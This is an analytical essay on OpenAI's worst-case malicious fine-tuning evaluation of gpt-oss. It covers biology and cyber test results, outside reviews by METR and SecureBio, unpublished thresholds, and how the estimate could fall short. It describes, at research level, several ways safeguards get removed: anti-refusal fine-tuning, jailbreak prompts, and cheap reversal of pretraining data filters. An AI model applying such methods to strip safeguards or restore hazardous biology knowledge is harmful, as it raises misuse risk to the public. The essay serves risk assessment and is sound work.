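OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training methods. In the model card, OpenAI attributes only this conclusion to the group and presents the claim about other open-weight models as its own finding. In its outside review, METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights.

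OpenAI also judged gpt-oss to be below High in AI self-improvement. The released model solved 62.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while o3 solved 69.1% and o4-mini solved 68.1%. The released model came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing changes that OpenAI's staff had made to the company's own code.

The claim about High is easier to defend in cybersecurity than in biology. No model could complete even the easier cyber ranges without help, and Wallace and colleagues describe every model they tested as meaningfully below High in that field. In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was close to High. If OpenAI had rated o3 slightly too low, or if its researchers had underestimated gpt-oss by a few points, the comparison would be weak evidence that gpt-oss was below High. The low scores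 on protocol troubleshooting give the claim some independent support.

The evidence for the claim about open-weight models is mixed but mostly favours OpenAI. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, at least one rival that had not been maliciously fine-tuned came close to the modified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues still found that the modified model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. OpenAI notes in the model card that no single open-weight model consistently outperforms the others.

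The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the modified and the original gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. The test has only 52 questions, so a difference normally has to be large to be significant. The lead didn't depend on malicious fine-tuning, since the original model had it too. Novices are especially likely to lack the practical skill this test measures, so a lead here is more worrying than one on a test of published facts.

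The claim also depended on timing. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to its own tests. It then concluded that these newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier. If OpenAI had finished testing a little earlier, the same scores would have looked like a larger step.

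### Two wordings of the claim about other models

OpenAI words this claim in two importantly different ways. In the introduction to the model card, it says that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Its reason is that on most tests, the ordinary performance of at least one existing open model "comes near to matching" that of gpt-oss after adversarial fine-tuning.

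Later in the same document, OpenAI says that on most tests another open-weight model already scores "at or near gpt-oss-120b", without mentioning fine-tuning. The model card's results describe the released model unless otherwise noted, so this is most naturally read as comparing the models as their developers published them. OpenAI also states its conclusion less firmly here, calling a significant advance "unlikely".

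The introduction makes the stronger claim, because it compares an unmodified rival with the worst version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could build. On OpenAI's tests, the claim holds in three of four cases if "near" covers small differences. It also holds on SecureBio's tests if a gap of 3 to 5 points counts as near, though DeepSeek R1-0528 came that close only with a browser.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have revised the claim after publication. Both wordings appear in the first PDF it published, in its web edition, and in a later edition on a preprint server. The preprint edition adds the jailbreak prompts that OpenAI used on the three rival models for the long-form questions about biological threats. Without them, a reader might suspect that refusals had lowered the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

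Wallace and colleagues are more cautious than the model card's introduction. They write that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier, and they warn that their estimate of marginal risk is noisy. Their wording fits the TroubleshootingBench result better than a plain no.

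## What did outside reviewers make of the method and its conclusions?

In October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, METR published its review of malicious fine-tuning. METR found that OpenAI had acted on five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and had only partly met the other, which was to provide clear criteria for rating a model High. Outsiders can therefore judge much of how OpenAI trained and tested gpt-oss, but they can't check how OpenAI used the scores to decide on a rating below High.

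OpenAI's model card names METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as the three outside reviewers. Kang is a researcher who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it engaged the three to "independently review and validate" its method.

Most of the outside review fell short of validation. METR commented on OpenAI's account of the method, and such comments can expose a bad plan but can't confirm the results. SecureBio also ran tests on the models OpenAI had trained, which are good evidence of how those models score. Training a separate worst-case gpt-oss to see whether it became more dangerous than OpenAI's version would be a much harder check. Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions any of the reviewers doing this.

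### The terms of METR's review

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and a one-hour session with the paper's authors. The test results in this material came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning. METR also received transcripts of the modified o4-mini's test runs. OpenAI received the reviewers' advice before running the experiments on gpt-oss.

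This order let METR suggest changes while OpenAI still had time to make them. But METR says it checked the later work against the published paper, so its view of the gpt-oss results depends heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI also limited the advice it would consider. A recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That would hardly be enough time for a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model's help, although such a trial would test for OpenAI's definition of High more directly than any set of questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of narrow assessment a methodology review. METR offered no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

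METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before it could publish. It had accepted similar terms for its report on GPT-5. METR says its conclusions stayed the same after OpenAI read the text, but that it made one material change at OpenAI's request. Its text had originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential.

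The deleted passage was about OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the main issue on which METR remains dissatisfied. Readers know that the draft and the final paper differed in some way that METR thought relevant, but not how. OpenAI may have been following an ordinary confidentiality rule, and it let METR publish both the complaint and the fact of the deletion. But the agreement still kept readers from seeing evidence about the one urgent request that OpenAI hadn't fully met.

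### The six urgent recommendations

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| More robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed an earlier version that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Biology training data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Plots of how scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots | Implemented |
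| Clear assumptions about the computing, expertise and data of low-resource attackers | Defined its assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, with refusals separated from lack of ability | Published scores for the anti-refusal version and described its training | Implemented |
| Clear criteria for High, with reasons for them and for using ProtocolQA | Described a holistic judgement and explained what ProtocolQA adds | Partly addressed |

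Correcting ProtocolQA, probably the test that mattered most for the release, lowered the models' scores, though METR doesn't say by how much. Lower scores supported a rating below High, which suited OpenAI, so a sceptical reader might wonder whether the corrected test was too harsh. This is less likely because OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench during the same review, and the models fell short of the experts there too.

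The advice on training data worked in the opposite direction, because more training should raise the score, but the modified model still fell short. OpenAI's model card oddly describes the aim of this step as "to confirm no harmful uplift", although a worst-case estimate is meant to produce as much harmful ability as possible and then measure it.

METR credits OpenAI with a plot for one evaluation, the tacit-knowledge test, but OpenAI's paper, by Wallace and colleagues, also includes plots of repeated attempts at capture-the-flag challenges.

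The answer on low-resource attackers is less satisfactory. The paper's seven-figure computing budget is small only by the standards of a large AI company. OpenAI says in the model card that it has left cost estimates for later. A reader therefore can't tell what a group with $10,000 could achieve, except from the anti-refusal version, which needs much less specialist data.

### How many recommendations did OpenAI adopt?

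METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six asked for additional evaluations or benchmarks, and three requested other information. One suggested a way to reduce the risk, which an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed.

METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference most likely comes from the request for criteria, which METR calls partly addressed and doesn't count, while OpenAI includes the "preparedness criteria" in its list of implemented recommendations.

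The model card doesn't contain the figure of nine out of 17, however. It gives only totals for all three reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. METR may have taken its nine from that high-urgency count, or OpenAI may have given METR a separate count.

The two sets of numbers are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. METR labelled six of its own as high-urgency, so at most 11 could be high-urgency, not 12. OpenAI presumably merged, split or relabelled some of them.

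Which recommendations OpenAI left out matters more than a difference of one in the count. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional evaluations. METR doesn't describe the four evaluation recommendations that OpenAI didn't implement, so readers can't judge whether they would have revealed anything important, but they do show that the reviewers wanted broader testing than OpenAI carried out.

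### The unpublished thresholds

OpenAI defines High capability in biology as meaningful help for novices, but its tests produce percentages. It therefore needs a rule or a judgement about which scores count as evidence of that much help.

METR asked for this rule and the reasons behind it. OpenAI replied that it considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors holistically. The Preparedness Framework also allows for holistic judgement. Including safeguards is strange, since the High level describes what a model can do.

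METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them.

Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before the experiment so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. This is valuable, but it reassures outsiders only if they can see the threshold or at least a dated record of it. Otherwise they have to take the company's word that it set the threshold in advance and kept to it.

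The choice of rule could have changed the result for gpt-oss. The modified model beat an expert baseline on two of OpenAI's four biology tests, so it would count as High if the rule required beating the baseline on half the tests, but not if the rule required beating it on all four.

OpenAI rated o3 below High even though the model fell short on only one of the older biology tests, ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting. So passing most of the tests evidently isn't enough for a High rating, and failure at troubleshooting seems to count heavily. OpenAI also calls ProtocolQA a "required component" of its assessment, which could mean either that a model has to pass the test to be rated High or only that OpenAI always has to run it.

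The threshold is also unclear. OpenAI reports two expert baselines for ProtocolQA, 42% and 54%, and doesn't say which one matters for a High rating. This makes no difference for gpt-oss, which scored below both. But if a later open-weight model scored 48% after malicious fine-tuning, it would be above one baseline and below the other, and outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied the same standard as before.

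Outsiders have even less information about thresholds for cybersecurity. The thresholds OpenAI mentioned to METR covered only biology and chemistry. In the model card, OpenAI says it compares capture-the-flag scores with thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, but that framework defines High by what a model can do in the real world and sets no score. The closest thing to a pass mark comes from Wallace and colleagues, who use both 50% and 75% when discussing how many attempts gpt-oss would need.

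OpenAI could publish its thresholds and explain any exceptions it makes. There is a reasonable case for using judgement to allow exceptions. A fixed pass mark applied to the faulty version of ProtocolQA, for example, could have produced the wrong rating. A model might also do well on a test because it had been trained on the answers, without being any more useful to a novice.

Ideally, METR says, developers would publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognizes that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did here with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

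That would let outsiders check whether OpenAI had followed its own rule, though the rule could still be too lenient. OpenAI had asked METR only whether its criteria were clear and whether it had elicited the evidence properly, so the review did not cover whether the thresholds were in the right place.

### Advice that OpenAI declined

In the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three recommendations that reviewers had labelled high-urgency, but doesn't say which reviewers made them. None of the three matches any of METR's six recommendations, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

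One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N scaffolding, which means choosing among several proposed answers or steps, in all its evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in some experiments and expected that rerunning every evaluation with it would add little. The small gains in cybersecurity support that expectation, but they are weaker evidence about biology.

Reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it imperfectly covers the real-world risk from troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measures something the other tests miss and that wider changes to the criteria were outside the scope of this release. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the experts on all the older biology tests, and its rating below High would have been much harder to defend. TroubleshootingBench would then have been the only one of OpenAI's biology tests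 that supported the lower rating.

The remaining recommendation concerned attackers who could put most questions to a powerful hosted model and turn to gpt-oss only when the hosted model refused. The reviewer suggested scoring each of the hosted model's refusals as zero, then substituting gpt-oss's answers for those refusals. If the combined score were much higher than either model's own score, the release would add a danger that testing each model separately can't detect.

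OpenAI declined to run the reviewer's proposed calculation because its hosted models seldom refused the harmless proxy questions, except on Gryphon Free Response, so there would be few refused questions for gpt-oss to answer instead. This is a fair objection to the calculation, but it doesn't address the reviewer's concern, because real attackers would ask harmful questions, which hosted models refuse much more often. The objection may also be weaker now, since SecureBio later found that some hosted models refused many of its harmless-looking biology questions.

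### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio provided the best outside evidence about what the modified gpt-oss could do. Its finding that the model was no better than o3 overall supports OpenAI's account. Since SecureBio tested models that OpenAI had trained, the results can't show whether a different training method would have produced a more dangerous model.

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss barely advanced what open-weight models could do has weaker support. SecureBio compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1-0528, and OpenAI says the browsing software used with DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty. The claim depends most on a later comparison with Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI ran internally and no outside tester in the model card confirmed.

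OpenAI describes no similar outside testing in cybersecurity. Kang has relevant expertise, but the model card mentions him only as a reviewer of the method. All the evidence that the cyber version was below High therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI says it responded to the reviews by replacing an outdated virology test with the latest version, but the change is hard to trace through its documents. Wallace and colleagues report the newer test, on which human experts averaged 22%. The results section of the model card still describes an older set of 350 questions, on which people averaged 40% and all the models scored higher. A reader who compares the two documents could easily mistake the gap in human scores for a disagreement about how good virologists are.

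### Peer review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, published a version of the paper by Wallace and colleagues in its 2026 proceedings. Conference reviewers usually judge a study's soundness, clarity and originality from the manuscript alone. They seldom repeat the experiments, and here they would have needed OpenAI's private data and training system to do so. Publication is evidence that the paper is good research, but it doesn't confirm that gpt-oss was below High.

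A security bug also disrupted ICLR's review process that year by leaving reviewers open to outside pressure. ICLR froze the reviewers' discussions and restored all reviews and scores to what they had been when the discussions began. It then gave every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The new chairs could still read the comments that authors and reviewers had already made.

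The abstract of the conference version ends differently from the one OpenAI first published. The original said the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the new version, Wallace and colleagues instead make a fairly vague claim about the release's effects, saying the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" is limited. Both abstracts say that gpt-oss may marginally increase biological capabilities.

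### What it would take to repeat the experiment

Anyone can download the released gpt-oss and fine-tune it, so outsiders could attempt their own worst-case estimate. Some of the material is public. Wallace and colleagues name several of the biology datasets they used, including the biology questions from GPQA and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Their capture-the-flag challenges came from competitions such as CSAW and Google's CTF.

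Repeating the study exactly would be much harder, because outsiders don't have OpenAI's internal datasets or its reinforcement learning system. They would also have trouble comparing their scores with OpenAI's, since OpenAI has kept some of the tests private, including the tacit-knowledge questions. That is reasonable, because models could learn the answers if they were public. Successfully repeating the biology work would also produce another model trained for harm, which the researchers would have to keep secure.

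An approximate repetition could still be useful, especially if its results contradicted OpenAI's. If an outside team with a smaller budget trained a version of gpt-oss that clearly beat OpenAI's on the same tests, that would show that OpenAI's estimate was too low. If the team's version did worse, the cause might simply be less data or weaker training methods, so the result would be little evidence of whether a more capable attacker could outdo OpenAI.

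## How far can such an estimate fall short of the true worst case?

OpenAI's results are safest to read as a lower bound on what someone could do with gpt-oss, although the model card says that OpenAI tested the model's "upper-bound capabilities" under "maximum elicitation conditions". No experiment can establish a literal upper bound. If researchers train a model and it scores 60% on a test, they have shown that it can reach at least 60%, but a different method might take it to 70%.

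OpenAI measured the highest score produced by any of the methods it tried. The true worst case is the highest score that any possible method could produce, including methods nobody has invented yet. Because the possible methods include the ones OpenAI tried, the true worst case is at least as bad as the measured one, apart from measurement noise.

It makes sense to call OpenAI's measured score an upper bound for weaker attackers, whose methods would be worse than OpenAI's. But it is a lower bound for the most capable people who will ever have the weights, and their results matter most because they can share altered copies with everyone else.

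Researchers can be more confident that they are near the maximum if scores level off as they try very different methods. Wallace and colleagues found some signs of this, since further forms of elicitation raised their scores only a little. But a single team chose these methods, so anything it overlooked could be missing from all of them. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have undershot the maximum.

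A shortfall could change the release decision only if it was larger than the gap between gpt-oss and the High threshold, and that gap seems to have been much narrower in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Small and incomplete training data

Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Specialists have to select and check good examples for advanced work, which limits how many a team can collect.

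*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the effect of gaps in the data, though for a different kind of model. It studies Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Evo 2's developers had deliberately left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of these viruses and measured how well it predicted the sequences of others.

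The results depended on how closely the viruses were related. When the researchers held out one species and trained on others in the same genus, the model learned to predict the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. This took 50 training steps and less than an hour on an H100 chip. When they held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the model improved much less. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence) by about 20%. In another, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

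If language models behave similarly, OpenAI's training would have improved gpt-oss on problems like those in its training datasets but done little for less similar ones. An attacker with data on a skill those datasets neglected could then improve the model more at that skill than OpenAI did. The comparison is loose, since troubleshooting an experiment is very different from predicting DNA, but it is a good reason not to treat a few datasets as a substitute for a whole field.

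The attacker would also need training data, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues may be a greater obstacle than computing. The paper cites a report that the WMDP datasets and tests, some of which OpenAI used in its training, cost more than $200,000 to make. It estimates that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help. An attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could probably pay for that, but might have trouble finding experts willing to help build a weapon.

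### Simple tools

A scaffold is the software around a model that runs its tools, stores its notes and controls what it sees next. OpenAI's scaffolds gave gpt-oss little more than a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies that got better results from hierarchical scaffolds, which help a model keep track of a long task and hand parts of it to copies of itself. They also suggest that specialist security software, combinations of several models, or a separate model to judge proposed answers might raise the scores.

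OpenAI's additional methods helped very little, but they weren't a good test of hierarchical scaffolds. Having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, for example, could help if the model often generated a good step but picked a worse one. It would help much less with poor time management and abandoned approaches, which caused many of the failures in the cyber tests. A scaffold that keeps track of the whole task is meant to address those failures, and Wallace and colleagues leave it as a possible future improvement.

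Attackers can also change a model's weights without fine-tuning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list several methods that have weakened the safety of other models, including merging, which combines the weights of different models, and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. They say worst-case estimates need to consider the full range of such changes. Most of their examples concern the loss of safeguards, though, and OpenAI had already brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero. The examples provide little evidence about whether merging or a similar method could add dangerous skills, which matters more for this estimate.

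### Knowledge that OpenAI filtered out

OpenAI's fine-tuning didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that its filters had removed before pre-training. But Wallace and colleagues found that o4-mini did no better than gpt-oss in biology, although OpenAI hadn't halved o4-mini's biology data as it had for gpt-oss. They take this as a sign that an attacker might not get "quick wins" from further pre-training on biology.

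In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. This removed 8% to 9% of the collection, including many harmless documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions from WMDP, and no better than chance when they judged full answers without seeing a list of options. Filtering had no visible effect on their general ability.

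The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, but the models remained resistant. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pre-training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's if the two teams filtered very differently. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so removing half of a dataset can leave them in the other half. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would miss little. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and complain that model cards often omit basic details such as how much data a developer removed.

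If OpenAI's filters worked well, the released gpt-oss model is safer, but OpenAI's worst-case estimate is more likely to be too low, because someone could put back knowledge that was missing from every version OpenAI tested. This risk is smaller if the filters did almost nothing, since gpt-oss would already have the knowledge and an attacker would have little to restore.

Restoring the missing knowledge might be cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had the data. Their claim that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 seems too strong, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the models were still resisting when the attacks ended. But O'Brien and colleagues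 also say that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. Even if restoring the knowledge in gpt-oss, a much larger model, cost 1,000 times as much, the bill would be about $100,000, well within the budget of OpenAI's assumed attacker.

Some evidence from biological models suggests that filtering is fragile. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses, the kind of data its developers had excluded. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had seen, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies wasn't statistically significant.

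Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape the immune system. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, the copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, although it had never seen that virus. EVEscape, a specialized tool built for the task, scored 0.8. The fine-tuning therefore restored some ability, but an attacker would do better to use EVEscape for this task. The researchers had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have lowered its scores.

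Maiwald and colleagues point out that Black and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability their fine-tuning had restored. Maiwald and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained protein models from scratch, with and without viral proteins, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Even for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning with about $80 of computing was enough to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins.

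It isn't clear how this extends to a model as large as gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover, in absolute terms and as a share of their original training, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that larger language models needed a smaller share of theirs. The filtered models in these studies had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the larger gpt-oss model.

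OpenAI's estimate included one way around the filter, because the biology version of its model could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given the relevant passage, so a browser might make up for much of what OpenAI removed. But a model with little knowledge of a subject may choose poor search terms or rely on unreliable sources. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices in the experts' own fields, but they know of no direct test of whether this also holds for large language models.

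### Actors with more money

OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover anyone richer than its assumed attacker. The biology start-up in METR's example is worrying because it could contribute to harm without intending to. It might train gpt-oss on years of its own laboratory records to get a better research assistant, then release the weights to attract customers or help other scientists. Someone else could then remove any remaining refusals.

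The start-up has enough money to start from another model or build its own, so gpt-oss may make little difference to it, though using gpt-oss does save the cost of the original training and leave more to spend on biology. The release is more likely to matter to the people who download the start-up's model, because most of them couldn't have built or retrained anything comparable.

One could reasonably hold the start-up responsible for testing what it publishes, but OpenAI's number would still not be a worst case for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for any harm. When they wrote, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Very few of those downloads will lead to serious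 retraining, but one well-funded project would be enough to exceed OpenAI's estimate.

### Better methods after release

OpenAI's tests used the methods of mid-2025, but people will use gpt-oss for years. Wallace and colleagues asked how much the model could improve with stronger elicitation and how easily someone could apply it after release, but they could answer only for methods that existed at the time.

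Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhangs" for abilities that a model has but doesn't show in its developer's usual tests. They cite a 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few examples and prolonging the model's reasoning raised its performance well above the advertised level. OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss already included some gains of this kind, because OpenAI trained the model extensively and tested it at its highest reasoning setting. But a developer can't measure gains from techniques that don't exist yet, and Casper and colleagues say that overhangs in open-weight models aren't well understood.

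O'Brien (2026), first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote on LessWrong in autumn 2026 that the paper was probably too optimistic about filtering. In summer 2025, he had assumed that a model with a search tool would offer an attacker little, because the attacker could search without it. He now thinks he based this too heavily on the chatbots of the time. He says that although he already knows how to program, he gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

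O'Brien's experience is only weak evidence about gpt-oss, because his agents use newer models as well as better software. But it suggests that testing a model mainly by asking it questions can miss what it could do as part of an automated system. The most direct way to measure how the latest training methods and scaffolds affect gpt-oss would be to repeat OpenAI's tests with them on the same weights every year or so.

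Defences are improving too, but a developer can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), for example, actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training instead of only filtering it out. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. OpenAI could use a method like this in its next open-weight model, but attackers can use new attack methods on gpt-oss as soon as they appear.

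### Test scores and real-world help

An estimate can also be too high. OpenAI's biology tests consist mostly of questions, and a model that answers them well may not help much with the laboratory work an attacker would still have to do.

The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

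Four of the 77 participants with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. This is surprising because the researchers had chosen the models for their performance on relevant biology tests, and leading models were already outscoring experts on several such tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

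The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with access to the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference close to statistical significance. The group with access also got further through most of the procedures. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small reduction in success, no effect and a substantial improvement.

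The trial began before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and nobody had trained the models in the trial specifically to help with dangerous biology. It also measured the average effect on novices, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone after four hours of training in using the models. A worst-case estimate has to consider the most successful users, who may be more persistent or better at getting useful answers. The results are good evidence that a high test score can overstate what a typical novice will achieve, but we can't infer from them how much a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss would help a determined attacker.

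Average performance can also understate the danger. Black and colleagues point out that an attacker can tolerate far more failure than a scientist developing a medicine. A model that usually gives useless answers but occasionally gives a dangerous one could score low and still be a serious threat, if the attacker can recognize the dangerous answer.

Weak elicitation makes the highest measured score too low, and generous tests make a given score look more dangerous than it is. Nobody has measured the size of either error for gpt-oss, so a developer can't assume that they cancel out.

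### Noise in small tests

Even perfect elicitation would leave some uncertainty, because every test has a limited number of questions. TroubleshootingBench has 52. If a model could correctly answer 50% of all the questions that experts could write in the same style, the standard error of its score on 52 random, independent questions would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 52), or about 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval would extend about 14 points either way (1.96 standard errors).

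The model could therefore easily score anywhere from 36% to 64%. By coincidence, the bottom of this range is almost exactly OpenAI's expert threshold of 36.4%. A model whose true score is well above the threshold would land at or below it about once in 40 tests. Running the model again on the same questions would average out the randomness in its answers but wouldn't correct for an unusually hard set of questions. To halve the range, OpenAI would need four times as many questions.

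Comparisons between models can be more precise if the models all answer the same questions. If two models that would each get 50% took separate tests of 52 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores would be about 19 points either way. On a shared test, a hard question tends to lower both scores and an easy one tends to raise both, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out.

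When both models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how often only one of them is right. Suppose this happens on 10 of the 52 questions, five for each model. The standard error of the difference is then √(10/52 ÷ 52), or about 6.1 points, and the interval shrinks to about 12 points either way. It would be narrower still if the models differed on fewer questions. Maiwald and colleagues used paired comparisons of this kind and could detect the effect of filtering on their largest model with only 31 sets of viral data.

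For the same reason, OpenAI's tests are better for judging whether the modified gpt-oss was ahead of o3 than for measuring its exact ability. The comparison with human experts on TroubleshootingBench is also more reliable because the experts answered the same 52 questions, although the threshold is uncertain because there were so few experts.

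## Should a modified model be judged against existing models or against a fixed limit?

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a fixed limit, its High threshold, to assess absolute risk, and with other open-weight models to assess marginal risk. In August 2025 both comparisons favoured release, so OpenAI didn't have to say which should decide. Models have improved so much since then that the two comparisons could now easily give different answers, at least in cybersecurity. When they do, there is a good case for giving the fixed limit more weight, because a series of releases that each add very little risk can add a great deal together.

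### The argument from marginal risk

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face. Anyone who wants to misuse the new model can misuse the old one instead, and nobody can recall the old one. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent very little harm.

Comparing a modified model with existing models makes sense if attackers could use an existing model as a substitute. It would have to be as capable at the tasks they care about, as easy to run and train, and still as capable after being trained for harm. If that model isn't public yet, the comparison also depends on somebody releasing it soon. A hosted model is a poorer substitute because its owner can still intervene.

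The claim that rival models are as capable as the modified gpt-oss relies on combining their results, because different rivals came close to it on different biology tests. Combining them is reasonable when the questions are separate, since an attacker can put each question to whichever model handles it best. It is less reasonable for a long project in which one model has to plan, search and correct its own mistakes.

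### Cost and size

Wallace and colleagues admit that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone. They say models could also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and in how often they make things up, but they didn't measure these differences.

If a weaker model sometimes succeeds at a task, it could be more dangerous than a stronger one because it is cheap enough to run many times. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with hosted ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt to attack a simulated network would cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weaker model, but an attacker could run it 38 times for the price of one GLM-5.2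 run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95<sup>38</sup>, or about 86%. Repeated runs don't help with a task that the model can't do at all.

A model's size also affects how much risk it adds. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 753 billion parameters, about six times as many as the larger gpt-oss, so it needs much more expensive hardware. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's Hugging Face page, shows 410,074 downloads in a month but only three fine-tuned versions. The true number could be higher, because people who train a model for harm may not publish the result. A model with the same scores as GLM-5.3 and a sixth of its size would probably add real risk, because far more people could afford to alter it.

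### Ability after further training

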